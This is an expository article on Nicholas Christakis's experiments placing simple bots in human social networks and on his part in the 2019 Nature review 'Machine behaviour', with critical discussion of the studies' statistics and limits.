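# Nicholas Christakis and the 2019 paper "Machine behaviour"

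## The 2017 experiment with bots in human groups

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian et al., 2019), a review in Nature with 23 authors, proposed a scientific field of the same name that would use observation and experiment to study how AI systems act. Nicholas Christakis, a sociologist and physician at Yale, was one of the authors, and the review cites his 2017 experiment throughout its discussion of people and machines acting together. A note in the reference list describes the experiment as an example of research on a hybrid system, a group in which people and machines interact and produce results together.

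### From watching networks to building them

Christakis directs Yale's Human Nature Lab and is known for research on how behaviour spreads through social networks. In much of that work, he and his colleagues used observational data on people who already knew one another and looked for signs of obesity, smoking or happiness passing between them. But if two friends both smoke, one may have picked up the habit from the other, or they may have become friends because they were already alike. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), which Christakis co-wrote, points out that statistical controls can't separate these two explanations when the likeness lies in something nobody measured.

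Experimenters can get around this by deciding who is connected to whom. The Human Nature Lab wrote its own software to do so, Breadboard, which brings people together online, gives each a position in an artificial social network and lets researchers measure what the group does. The lab's *Experiments with Online Networks* describes these groups as temporary artificial "societies" of real people and reports more than 20,000 participants.

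In an early example, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested whether cooperation lasts longer when people can change their partners. Cooperating meant giving something up to benefit others in the group. The groups averaged 20 people. In each round, a player made one choice for all neighbours: spend 50 points per neighbour to give each of them 100, or spend nothing. Some networks stayed fixed. In others, the software picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round, told one member of each pair how the other had just behaved, and offered a chance to make or break the link. Cooperation declined in the fixed networks and at 10%, but it lasted at 30% because players dropped those who gave nothing and sought out those who gave, which made giving worthwhile.

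### A game that no player can see whole

In the 2011 game, each player had a selfish reason to hold back. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied a different kind of group failure, in which everyone wants the same outcome but the group can't find it. Christakis and Hirokazu Shirado, who was then also at Yale, designed the study, analysed the results and wrote the paper together. Shirado collected the data and ran the statistics, and Christakis obtained the funding.

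The experiment used a colouring game that Kearns, Suri and Montfort had tried on human networks in 2006. Each of twenty players in a network chooses green, orange or purple and may change colour at any time. The group succeeds when no two neighbours share a colour. Players see only their own colour and their neighbours' colours, so a player who differs from all their neighbours can't tell whether players elsewhere in the network still have a conflict.

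Each network had between 6 and 13,824 valid colourings. Six is the minimum because the three colours in any solution can be swapped round in six ways. Shirado and Christakis paid each player $2 for turning up and a bonus of up to $3, which shrank over time and fell to zero if the group had not finished within five minutes.

Groups made up only of people solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. What stopped the others was usually not carelessness. A small example shows the trap. Four players, A, B, C and D, stand in a line, each linked to the next, with only two colours available. They start like this:

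| | A | B | C | D | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | green | purple | purple | green | 1 |
| A switches at random | purple | purple | purple | green | 2 |
| B responds | purple | green | purple | green | 0 |

At the start B and C clash. If B turns green, B stops clashing with C and starts clashing with A, so B gains nothing by moving, and C is in the same position on the other side. A and D have no clash at all and no reason to do anything. Four sensible players can sit there until time runs out. Now suppose A turns purple for no reason. That makes things worse, since there are two clashes where there was one, but B now has purple on both sides and gains by turning green. The line is solved. (B does have to be quick, because A now has a reason to switch back.)

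The group is trying to reduce the number of clashes to zero. In the language of optimization, the starting position is a local minimum, because no single player's move reduces the number of clashes, yet a better arrangement exists. To reach it, someone has to increase the number of clashes for a while. Shirado and Christakis saw signs of this in the games without bots, where groups did best when their three best-connected members made "wrong" moves occasionally, rather than never or often. That was only a correlation across 30 games, and the way to test it was to introduce wrong moves deliberately.

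### Three bots and a random number

The bots were software agents that took part in the group by following a programmed rule. Every 1.5 seconds, roughly a person's reaction time in a pilot test, each bot drew a random number between 0 and 1. If the number was below a set threshold, the bot chose one of the three colours at random. Otherwise it chose the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its current colour if that was already the least common.

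Shirado and Christakis set the bots' noise, the deliberate randomness in their choices, at 0%, 10% or 30%. At 10%, a bot made about 40 decisions a minute. Four of these were random, and about one of those four picked the colour the bot was already showing. The bots had no memory and did not learn. They count as AI in the 2019 review only because Rahwan and colleagues use "AI agents" liberally, for both simple and complex algorithms.

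Three bots took the places of three people. They occupied the positions with the most neighbours, those with the fewest, or random ones. Each of the nine combinations of three noise levels and three kinds of position got 20 sessions. With 30 human-only sessions and 20 of a special kind, explained below, the total was 230 networks and 4,000 people, none of whom played twice. *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, the paper's supplement, contains the result of every session. Each cell in the table below gives the number of games solved out of 20 and the median time, with unsolved games entered at the 300-second limit.

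| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 12; 170.6 s | 17; 103.1 s | 10; 298.1 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 10; 267.2 s | 13; 159.3 s | 14; 70.6 s |
| Random | 9; 300.0 s | 11; 269.1 s | 10; 297.3 s |

The famous result is in the middle cell of the top row. Groups with slightly noisy bots in central positions solved 85% of their games, compared with 67% for human-only groups, and the bots cut the median time by 55.6%, from 232.4 seconds to 103.1. Of the nine bot conditions, only this one differed significantly from the human-only groups (P = 0.015, so a gap this large would occur by chance about 15 times in 1,000 if the bots made no difference).

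Making nine comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so Shirado and Christakis first tested whether the conditions differed at all, and they did (P = 0.024). A stricter correction would require a P value below about 0.0056 for any single comparison. The main test misses that threshold, but a version that adjusts for how hard each network was narrowly meets it (P = 0.005). The effect therefore looks real, but with only 20 games per condition, its direction is more reliable than the exact figure of 55.6%.

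The fastest median time in the table, 70.6 seconds, came from groups with very noisy bots at the edge of the network, a result that gets little discussion in the main paper. Six of those 20 games never finished, and the difference from the human-only groups was not significant (P = 0.285), so the result may well be due to chance. Still, the simple reading that only slightly noisy bots at the center of the network help rests partly on which conditions had enough data to reach statistical significance.

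When the bots were in the centre of the network, the effect of noise fits the four-player example well. Bots with no noise reduced the total number of clashes but made the unresolvable ones last longer, because they played sensibly and got stuck. Bots with 30% noise broke up the stuck positions but kept creating new clashes. Only 10% noise reduced both the number of clashes and the duration of the unresolvable ones. The benefit was greatest in networks with few solutions, which makes sense if networks with many solutions have fewer positions where players get stuck.

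In the special sessions, Shirado and Christakis fixed the colours of the three central positions to match a complete solution they had worked out in advance. These groups solved 18 of 20 games, with a median time of 133.1 seconds, a result statistically indistinguishable from that of the groups with 10%-noise bots. Choosing the fixed colours required full knowledge of the network, because fixing three colours at random made the network unsolvable in 62% of simulations. The groups with bots did about as well even though the bots had access only to their neighbours' colours.

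### Beyond the bots' own neighbours

Bots help directly when their colour changes give the people linked to them useful moves that weren't available before, as A's switch did for B. They also help indirectly, through what happens between people. In the four-player line, C escapes the clash too, though C has no link to A and never sees what A did.

Shirado and Christakis found that placing bots with 10% noise at the centre of the network shortened unresolvable clashes, even between two people who had no bot as a neighbour. In human-only games, players made a locally wrong move at about 4% of their opportunities. According to the regression in the supplement, each additional 10%-noise bot among a player's neighbours raised the odds of such a move by about a fifth. With these bots, well-connected players became more erratic, while players at the edge of the network became steadier. Bots without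 noise made the people around them more rigid, and bots with 30% noise made even players at the edge more erratic.

Shirado and Christakis conclude that simple bots can serve a "teaching function" by changing how people interact. There is good evidence that people's behaviour changed during the game. But "teaching" suggests a lasting effect, and they did not remove the bots in any session to test whether people kept playing differently. Colour changes passing from neighbour to neighbour could explain much of the benefit to players far from the bots, even if nobody learned anything.

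Players afterwards rated how satisfied they were with their neighbours' actions. They gave lower ratings when the bots around them had been noisier, and they preferred the bots with no noise to the ones that sped the group up. To a player, a random move looks like a neighbour's mistake even when it helps the group.

Nobody had told these players that some of their neighbours were bots. To test whether that mattered, Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more sessions with 340 new people, on the same networks as in the successful condition, and marked each bot with a "B" on its neighbours' screens. The new players did not know how the bots would behave. One wrote afterwards of working more with the non-bots, suspecting that the bots more or less knew what they were doing. Another decided to keep changing colour so that the bots could settle their clashes elsewhere.

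The paper concludes that the bots still help when people know about them. The typical solution time rose from 103.1 seconds to 153.4, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.435). With only 20 games in each condition, a moderate slowdown would be easy to miss, so this is weak evidence that labeling the bots makes no difference.

### What the game leaves out

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, who played anonymously for a few dollars. A session, including the tutorial, took no more than half an hour, and the game itself lasted at most five minutes. That left no time for reputations to form or for irritation with an erratic neighbour to have consequences. Unlike in the 2011 experiment, players could not drop a neighbour. Given the satisfaction ratings, the noisy bots might not have kept their central positions if people had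 been free to cut them off. Shirado and Christakis list group size, the shape of the network, the share of bots, changing links and the presence of norms or sanctions as topics for later work.

A more basic limit is that everyone in the game wanted the same thing. Simon Gächter, an economist at Nottingham, raised this in a commentary in the same issue of Nature, *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (2017). He compared the colouring game with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a rabbit. Either hunter is sure to catch a rabbit alone, but they catch the stag only if both go for it, so a player who gives up the safe choice risks getting nothing. Models of such games in which players occasionally make mistakes predict that groups end up with the rabbit, the worse outcome. Experiments support this prediction, particularly in large groups where everyone plays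 everyone else.

Noise can make a group perform worse when its members have individual interests to protect. In the colouring game, a player in a temporary clash lost only the few seconds that the whole group lost. Gächter suggested repeating the network experiment with local rewards added, so that people in a comfortable position would have a reason not to change, as they might in a supply chain or a large organization.

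## The 2019 paper and Christakis's part in it

According to Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the idea for *Machine behaviour* came from Iyad Rahwan, a computational social scientist then at the MIT Media Lab, rather than from Christakis. In October 2017, Rahwan and a colleague, Manuel Cebrian, were sitting in Harvard Yard trying to describe the kind of research they did. Rahwan was friends with Iain Couzin, a leading researcher on animal behaviour, and found it odd that Couzin wasn't studying online bots and that only computer scientists studied algorithms. Eighteen months later, Nature published the review, with Couzin and Christakis among its authors.

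### Why the builders' own tests are not enough

Rahwan and colleagues begin by describing how common algorithms had become. By 2019 they ranked news, scored borrowers, set prices, traded shares, guided police patrols and drove cars. Most of the scientists who studied these systems had also built them, and builders mainly want to know whether a system does its job. They check that a classifier reaches the benchmark accuracy, or that a car can navigate in different kinds of weather.

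A system can pass such tests and still do harm that nobody looked for. *Studying the behavior of AI*, the MIT Media Lab's announcement of the paper, gives a hypothetical example. A company sells a driverless car as the safest on the market. It is so safe partly because it moves three inches to the right within its lane when a big truck pulls up on its left, but occasionally there is a cyclist on the right. Rahwan suggests that over a million rides, such a car might kill three times as many cyclists as another model, and a test of passenger safety would never reveal it.

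Reading the code might not reveal it either. Companies usually keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders see only a system's inputs and outputs. Even full access may not be enough, because a short program can produce a trained model too complex for its own makers to interpret. What a machine does also depends on its surroundings, which the machine itself may be changing. In the example, the harm depends on how often cyclists ride alongside cars that are next to trucks, and the lane-keeping software doesn't contain that information.

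Rahwan and colleagues want researchers to observe machines in use, with the tools of the behavioural sciences: randomized experiments, population statistics, and methods for inferring causes from observational data. They say engineers rarely get formal training in these methods, while behavioural scientists who have the training often can't judge whether an AI technique is any good. They cite no evidence for this generalization, which is a little unfair to engineers at large websites, who routinely run randomized experiments on their users. But those experiments are usually meant to improve a product, and Rahwan and colleagues object mainly to what people choose to measure.

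### Four questions about one car

The review takes its framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen's four questions concern a behaviour's mechanism, development, function and evolution. Biologists can explain a bird's song, for example, by how the young bird learned it or by the history of the species. Both explanations may be right, and a full account needs both. Rahwan and colleagues use driverless cars to illustrate each question, and the car that edges away from trucks fits their scheme well.

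Its mechanism is whatever produces the movement at the time. The sensors detect the truck, the software classifies it and chooses a response, and the steering carries that out. A car with a worse camera might behave differently while running the same algorithm.

Development is how the car acquired the behaviour. An engineer may have written a rule about trucks, the behaviour may have emerged from the training driving data, or the company may have added it in an update after the sale.

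For an animal, the function of a behaviour is its contribution to survival and reproduction. For a machine, "Machine behaviour" looks at what the behaviour does for the people and institutions that decide which machines get built and copied. Cars that don't put their own passengers first may sell less well unless regulators step in. The lane shift could therefore spread because buyers like it, and the cyclists it endangers aren't buying the car. This could happen even if the engineers never meant to trade one group's safety against another's.

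Evolution covers the longer history. Developers reuse old code, so a car may behave as it does because of choices that made sense in some earlier system. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with animals is weakest here. Most animals inherit their genes once, from two parents, but a car company can send a single "mutation" to millions of cars overnight. Rival companies can also share software and training data, though patents and privacy law block other kinds of copying.

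"Machine behaviour" says computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but paid less attention to function and evolution. That supports the case for bringing in other disciplines, since explaining function requires looking at markets and law. Still, the framework is closer to a checklist than a theory. It would not have predicted the cyclists' deaths, though someone who had explained the steering software could use it to see that there was more to explain. Rahwan seems to have held a similar view. He told Quanta Magazine that the field might begin with a "categorizing butterflies" phase before it developed theories of how machines change.

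### From single machines to hybrid systems

Researchers can ask all four questions at three scales. At the individual scale, they might test one car in many conditions, or compare how different companies' cars overtake in the same conditions. At the collective scale, they study machines interacting with one another. The review's main example is financial trading, where algorithms respond to each other faster than any person can and have contributed to flash crashes, sudden market falls that nobody intended. In the Quanta interview, Rahwan gives the example of cars that use a signalling system to smooth out traffic jams. If each car also learns from its own experience, the signalling and the learning might together produce a driving pattern that nobody programmed.

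At the third, hybrid scale, people and machines act together, as on a street with both human drivers and driverless cars. Rahwan and colleagues consider this one of the field's most important and most technically difficult areas, and they divide it into three parts.

One part of the review deals with how machines shape people, often as a side effect of something useful. Dating sites help people find partners, but their matching algorithms may also change who ends up with whom. Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist and co-author of the review, described how this could happen in an interview for Farrow's *Understanding machine behaviour* (2019). People already tend to associate with others like themselves (homophily). Dating sites let them choose strangers by their attributes, and social networks suggest friends they will probably like. Chance friendships between unlike people become rarer,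 which could leave society more segregated even though every user got what they asked for.

The review raises similar questions about news filters and public opinion, bots and elections, and robots in schools and care homes. It also raises the question of when people are willing to take advice from a machine. This part contains mostly questions and few findings.

People also shape machines. Engineers choose the algorithm, the feedback and the training data, and everyone else supplies much of that data by clicking, buying and driving. When a machine behaves badly, the cause may be the algorithm, the data or a combination of the two. One way to find out is to train the same algorithm on different data and see whether the behaviour goes away.

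Rahwan and colleagues separate these two directions of influence only for convenience, because in most AI systems both operate at once. They call the result "co-behaviour". Suppose a shopping site recommends products according to what customers have bought. Customers buy some things because the site recommended them, and the site then uses those purchases to choose its next recommendations. Eventually, a product may be a bestseller because people like it or because some early sales led the site to recommend it widely, and researchers can't tell which from the sales figures alone. They will conclude that the algorithm discovered customers' tastes if they treat those tastes as fixed, and will miss how the algorithm is changing if they treat it as fixed.

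Mixed traffic could work the same way. If human drivers learn that driverless cars always give way, they may start cutting in front of them. Engineers would then change how the cars respond, and the drivers would adapt again.

"Machine behaviour" cites laboratory evidence on people and machines together, including Christakis's 2017 finding that simple bots can help people coordinate. It also cites a 2018 study by Jacob Crandall, another co-author, and colleagues, in which bots cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with one another. In the 2017 experiment, the bots changed how people played but could not learn from the players, so it covered only one direction of the feedback loop.

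"Machine behaviour" calls for two kinds of research that a five-minute game among strangers can't provide. It describes an urgent need to study feedback loops in natural settings, where people use algorithms to make decisions and those decisions then become training data. It also asks for research on how hybrid systems develop over longer periods, especially how machines change the way people deal with each other.

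### Objections and replies

The paper ends with the difficulties its authors expected. One is that saying machines "behave" may suggest that they are responsible for what they do. Rahwan and colleagues reply that when a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible, yet it is still useful to study how dogs behave. Rahwan gave Quanta a similar answer to critics such as Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, who objects that talk of machine agency takes responsibility away from people. He said that biologists study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms without supposing that these organisms have free will.

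That is a good defence of the word "behaviour", but Rahwan was less careful with "agency". In the same interview he said that machines increasingly have it, and in the MIT Media Lab announcement he spoke of "the rise of machines with agency". The dog comparison also relies on there being one obvious owner, whereas a driverless car has a manufacturer, software suppliers and someone sitting in it. The review doesn't discuss how to divide responsibility among them.

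Another objection is that treating an AI system as an agent distracts from the data behind it. Rahwan and colleagues agree that no behaviour can be fully separated from the data that produced it. They propose studying the same system across many environments, much as political scientists compare behaviour across populations and institutions. This reply is reasonable if researchers can vary the training data. If a company keeps the data secret, researchers can vary only the situations in which they test the finished system.

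"Machine behaviour" borrows from ethology but warns against seeing machines as animals or people, because machines may show forms of intelligence unlike anything in biology. It adds that AI scientists can take their subjects apart and modify them far more easily than biologists can. That weakens the analogy with a naturalist watching from a distance. Rahwan told Quanta that he liked the term "behavior" because it stresses what an observer can see. But answering the paper's question about mechanism also requires continued work on interpretability, meaning methods for understanding what goes on inside a model.

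The paper offers less on ethics and law. Experiments on a working platform could harm its ordinary users, and Rahwan and colleagues call for careful oversight and standardized frameworks without proposing any. Researchers may also need to pose as different customers to learn whether a shop charges people different prices, and this can violate the site's terms of service. In 2019 it was unclear whether they could face penalties for this under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law. Alan Mislove, one of the paper's authors, was already among the plaintiffs challenging part of the Act in court.

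These obstacles most hinder the research that "Machine behaviour" recommends most strongly, long-term studies of real platforms. Christakis's method largely avoids them. His laboratory builds its own networks, so it needs no access to a company's algorithm, but the setting is artificial.

### What Christakis contributed

"Machine behaviour" lists Christakis eighth among its 23 authors. His position doesn't indicate his role, because the list is almost alphabetical after the first three names. Those three, Rahwan, Cebrian and Nick Obradovich, are credited as equal contributors. According to the contribution statement, they conceived the idea, produced the figures and drafted the manuscript, and all the authors, including Christakis, "contributed content" and helped to refine and edit the text.

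"Contributed content" could describe a large contribution or a very small one. Hugo Larochelle, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, told Farrow that Rahwan had asked him to contribute to the technical parts on computer science and machine learning. Jackson said he was involved because he studies networks. If Rahwan recruited Christakis in the same way, Christakis would most obviously have contributed to the material on people and machines together. But several other authors also knew that subject, among them Jackson, Crandall and Nicholas Jennings, whose work on "human–agent collectives" the review cites alongside Christakis's.

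Rahwan also wanted well-known names to help make the work legitimate. He told Quanta Magazine that the group had labelled a field more than invented one, that having a label helps with legitimacy, and that it sends "a very strong signal" when people "of high stature" sign such a paper. Christakis was plainly useful in that way, however much he wrote. He also helped publicize the paper. The interviews with its authors listed in *Conversations in Machine Behaviour* include one with him and Rahwan, titled "Social Learning and Artificial Intelligence".

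The reference list gives better evidence of his influence. Rahwan and colleagues cite the 2017 experiment seven times, more often than any other work, and four of those citations are in the section on hybrid systems. It is also one of only nine references out of 145 with an explanatory note. Some of the citations are only loosely relevant. One supports a statement that autonomous agents are likely to affect "sharing", although the players in the colouring game shared nothing. Another concerns whether human-like machines make people uncomfortable. Players did rate their satisfaction with their neighbours, but the bots were human-like only in that people mistook them for players.

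Christakis's work clearly influenced the hybrid passages, but that doesn't mean he wrote them. According to the contribution statement, the three leads drafted the manuscript. The call for research on how machines may modify human social interactions is one of the sentences closest to his interests, but it doesn't cite his experiment.

### The essay in The Atlantic

A better source for Christakis's own views is *How AI Will Rewire Us*, his essay in the April 2019 issue of The Atlantic, which asked how AI would change the way people treat one another. He argued that humans have evolved a "social suite" of capacities, including love, friendship, cooperation and teaching, and that inventions such as the printing press and the telephone left these basically intact. He thought AI might change them, because people increasingly deal with machines that look and act like humans.

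Much of his evidence came from his own laboratory. In one experiment, a robot that admitted its mistakes improved communication among the people working with it. He also cited the colouring game, writing that groups with mistake-prone bots "consistently outperformed" groups whose bots made no mistakes. That is too strong, because in the central positions the noisiest bots did no better than the error-free ones.

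In a third experiment, bots did harm. Several thousand people received money to use over several rounds of an online game. In each round they could keep it or give some or all of it to their neighbours, and the experimenters doubled whatever they gave. Early on, about two-thirds of the players were generous, which made sense if they expected their neighbours to be generous in return. Christakis and his colleagues then added a few bots that posed as people and behaved selfishly. The bots turned generous people into what he called "selfish jerks", and eventually the human players stopped cooperating altogether.

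The essay doesn't give the number of bots or the results for comparable groups without them. The second omission matters more because cooperation also declined in fixed networks without bots in the 2011 experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis. Some of the decline in the new game might have happened anyway, and readers can't tell from the essay how much the bots added.

The essay and the review have much in common. Christakis mentions the new field of "machine behavior" and describes its subject as "a new class of social actors". The accepted manuscript of the review has "a new class of actors", so the word "social" is his addition. He also presents "hybrid systems" as his own term. In the review, the phrase appears in quotation marks with citations to his 2017 experiment and to Jennings.

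His emphasis is narrower, however, as his treatment of driverless cars shows. "Machine behaviour" covers why a car behaves as it does and why that behaviour spreads. Christakis is more interested in how the car affects other drivers. Someone who has driven for a while beside a car moving at a perfectly steady speed might grow less attentive, then cause an accident miles away among people who were never near the driverless car. Or driving near such cars might make people drive better. He doesn't claim to know which. He calls such effects "social spillovers" and compares them to pollution and secondhand smoke, where society may intervene because one person's actions affect others. He points out that car makers have to fit brake lights largely for the benefit of the people behind.

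Christakis's essay leaves out much of what the review covers. He doesn't mention pricing algorithms that collude with their rivals or parole software that discriminates by race, both standard cases for machine behaviour, and he says little about how people shape machines. He adds a focus on effects between people, including those who never used the machine, whereas the review's hybrid section deals mostly with how people and machines affect each other.

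Several of his larger worries had little evidence behind them in 2019. He reports that parents fear their children's rudeness to digital assistants will carry over to people, but he cites no study showing that it does. He had firmer evidence from the political scientist Kevin Munger, whose bots replied to people who had sent racist abuse online and reminded them that the target was a human being. Under certain circumstances, the abusers used less racist language for more than a month. The review called for studies like this one, which took place outside the laboratory and followed people for longer than a single session.

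Christakis made a similar case in The Economist in 2023, in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, this time with evidence from Rahwan's group. About 5% of people were dishonest when they reported the result of a dice roll themselves, compared with 50% when they could delegate the dishonesty to a machine.

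## The laboratory's studies of people and machines from 2020 to 2026

After the review, Christakis and his colleagues mainly studied how a machine in a group changes the way people treat each other, which is one part of the review's hybrid scale. They studied a talking robot, bots that alter who is connected to whom, and small remote-controlled cars. Their 2026 study uses a mathematical model and has no human participants.

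### A robot that apologizes and bots that cut ties

Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, reported in full an experiment Christakis had mentioned in The Atlantic, involving a robot that admits its mistakes. They formed 51 teams, each with three people and a small humanoid robot, to play 30 rounds of a tablet game about laying railway track. If one player failed, the whole team failed, and the researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed twice. In some teams the robot ended each round with a "vulnerable" remark, such as an apology, a personal story or a deliberately corny joke. In others it made a factual comment, and in the rest it stayed silent. People with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, mostly to each other, compared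 with 124 seconds for those with the factual robot and 120 for those with the silent one. Because the vulnerable remarks mixed apologies with stories and jokes, the experiment can't show that admitting mistakes was what made people talk more.

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis returned to the problem of fading cooperation from the 2011 experiment. They put 1,024 people into 64 groups of 16 for 30 rounds, and giving again cost half of what each neighbour received. Without bots, the share who gave fell from 65.1% to 36.4%. Adding bots that always gave did not stop the decline, nor did adding tit-for-tat bots, which copy their human neighbour's choice from the previous round.

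Some bots raised cooperation by changing the network. After each round, they offered their human neighbours a chance to drop someone who had just given nothing. In these groups cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. The groups happened to start below the average of 68.2%, which slightly exaggerates the rise, but they finished far above the groups without bots. Bots that offered changes at random kept cooperation steady at about 68%, so some of the benefit came from having more chances to change partners. When bots instead introduced people who gave nothing to people who gave, cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%. In eight further groups, a single bot raised cooperation by helping generous people drop neighbours who gave nothing and, once they had only generous neighbours, introducing them to more generous people.

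### Who gives way on a narrow road

Unlike the 2020 bots, the machines in the laboratory's driving study could make choices for people. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive model cars in pairs over the internet. The cars, which were about 6.5 centimetres long and carried cameras, started at opposite ends of a one-lane road and drove towards each other. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Each driver's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank until they reached the far end, and drivers who crashed or took longer than 30 seconds got no bonus. Each pair played ten rounds.

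This is the game of chicken. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run, 6 for swerving and none for a crash. A driver who expects the other to go straight should swerve, and one who expects the other to swerve should go straight. If both swerve every time, each gets 6 points a round. If they take turns giving way, each averages 8, so two people who meet repeatedly have a reason to develop a habit of reciprocity.

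Shirado and colleagues compared two kinds of driving assistance. Automatic braking stopped the car once, at a fixed distance from the other car, and left the driver to decide what to do next. Automatic steering steered the car off the road at the last moment if the driver hadn't. Some pairs of drivers had one system, some had both, and some had neither. Both drivers in a pair always had the same assistance and knew it. Half the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

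| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Each figure comes from only 15 pairs, and each pair's ten rounds are not independent, so the exact percentages could easily shift. It is harder to dismiss the finding that none of the 30 pairs with automatic steering alone ever took turns.

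Turn-taking can start only if one driver gives way early enough for the other to benefit, and automatic braking gave people time to do this. Without messages, the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way rose from 34.6% to 48.6%. The increase in turn-taking itself was too small to be statistically significant.

With automatic steering, drivers sped up, sent fewer messages, and on about 97% of occasions still hadn't swerved when the warning came. When both cars swerved at once, neither driver had done the other a favour that could be returned. By the researchers' measure, drivers behaved in a purely self-interested way 13.6% of the time without assistance and 79.3% of the time with automatic steering. The researchers treated an automatic swerve as giving the other driver nothing, so the increase partly reflects people leaving the swerving to the car rather than a change in character.

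The payoffs explain much of this. With automatic steering, two drivers who both go straight no longer crash, and each gets 10 minus the cost of the automatic swerve. If that cost is 4 or less, going straight is never the worse choice. If it is below 2, both drivers earn more by always going straight than by taking turns. Drivers with automatic steering earned more than drivers in any other condition, including those who had learned to take turns, so it is understandable that they abandoned the practice.

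Shirado and colleagues anticipated this objection. In cars with both systems, the automatic swerve came after a stop and at reduced speed, so it cost more than swerving by hand. Taking turns paid best. Yet when these pairs could send messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for pairs with no assistance. This is the study's best evidence that something besides money changed. Perhaps drivers who knew they couldn't collide head-on no longer saw a problem they had to solve together.

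The researchers also found that, among pairs with messages, drivers without assistance earned 14.7% less per round than those with automatic steering. They describe this gap as a "surcharge" for the chance to reciprocate. But drivers didn't choose to pay it, because the researchers assigned them to their conditions, so the survey after the game is better evidence that people value reciprocity. In the survey, drivers were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of how much they had earned.

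To find out whether the effect outlasted the technology, Shirado and colleagues ran 30 of the 150 pairs separately and changed the steering after round five. Drivers quickly stopped giving way when the researchers switched automatic steering on, but didn't start again when they switched it off. One driver in a pair still gave way only about as often as expected had the steering stayed on (P = 0.826). The researchers conclude that recovery may take effort and time. That may be right, but they only failed to detect a change in 15 pairs over five rounds of at most 30 seconds each, which can't show how long such a habit would last on a real road.

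In a follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues found that a more realistic setting made people communicate and reciprocate more, but that automatic steering outweighed this benefit when the two were combined.

### Passing words across a network

Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, tested whether bots could help groups search for ideas, using nouns to represent the ideas. They placed 1,875 people in 125 networks of 15. Over 25 rounds, players guessed nouns, scored more for guesses closer in meaning to a hidden target, and saw their neighbours' latest guesses and scores. In some games, two bots, not identified as such, picked up guesses in one part of the network and passed them to another. People in networks made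 better guesses on average than people working alone, but adding bots made no overall difference. In easier searches, bots that passed on the guess most similar to the others around it improved the group's average guess but not its best one.

Christakis stated the result more strongly in a talk to radiologists in December 2024. Dargan, in the Radiological Society of North America's daily bulletin, quotes him as saying that adding the bots "helps the groups of people perform better".

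### How many bots a network needs

In the experiments, the researchers just picked how many bots to use. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) worked out mathematically how many would be best.

Their model places bots at random in a network where everyone else either cooperates or defects. In the simplest version, a donation game, a cooperator gives up c to give a neighbour a benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. At each step, one randomly chosen individual copies a neighbour, favouring those who have earned more. Very occasionally, someone picks a behaviour at random instead. The bots never change, and in the basic version nobody copies them, so they matter only through their effect on earnings. A cooperator earns b − c from a reciprocating bot, the same as from another cooperator, while a defector earns nothing from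 it. A neutral bot adds nothing to anyone's earnings.

Suppose everyone has k neighbours. Without bots, cooperation is more common than defection in the long run only if b/c is greater than k. If it isn't, reciprocating bots can tip the balance once their share of the network exceeds

((c/b)k − 1) / (k − 1),

or zero if that is negative. With four neighbours and a cost of half the benefit, this gives (0.5 × 4 − 1) / (4 − 1), or one third. For neutral bots, the denominator is also multiplied by c/b, and the minimum doubles to two thirds.

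Neutral bots help because they thin out the network, so cooperators have fewer people to help and less contact with defectors. Rearranging the formula shows that with a share p of neutral bots, b/c has to exceed only 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p) instead of k. When two thirds of the network are bots, the threshold in this example falls from four to two, which a benefit of twice the cost reaches.

The minimum share of bots only gets cooperation past the halfway mark, and a higher share produces the most cooperation. For reciprocating bots, this optimum is somewhat above c/b. In the same example, the model's equations give an optimum of about 59%, compared with a minimum of one third. The equations are also less reliable in this range, because simulations start to differ from their predictions when bots outnumber everyone else.

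Beyond the optimal number, adding bots reduces cooperation. Cooperators do well when they are next to each other, and cooperation spreads when a defector copies a successful cooperator nearby. A bot in between separates the cooperators and leaves the defector with nobody to copy. When almost every neighbour is a bot, imitation is rare, and occasional random choices leave cooperation at about half. Fu and colleagues call this a "Goldilocks" effect. In the basic model, though, cooperation never falls back below half, so too many bots is still better than none.

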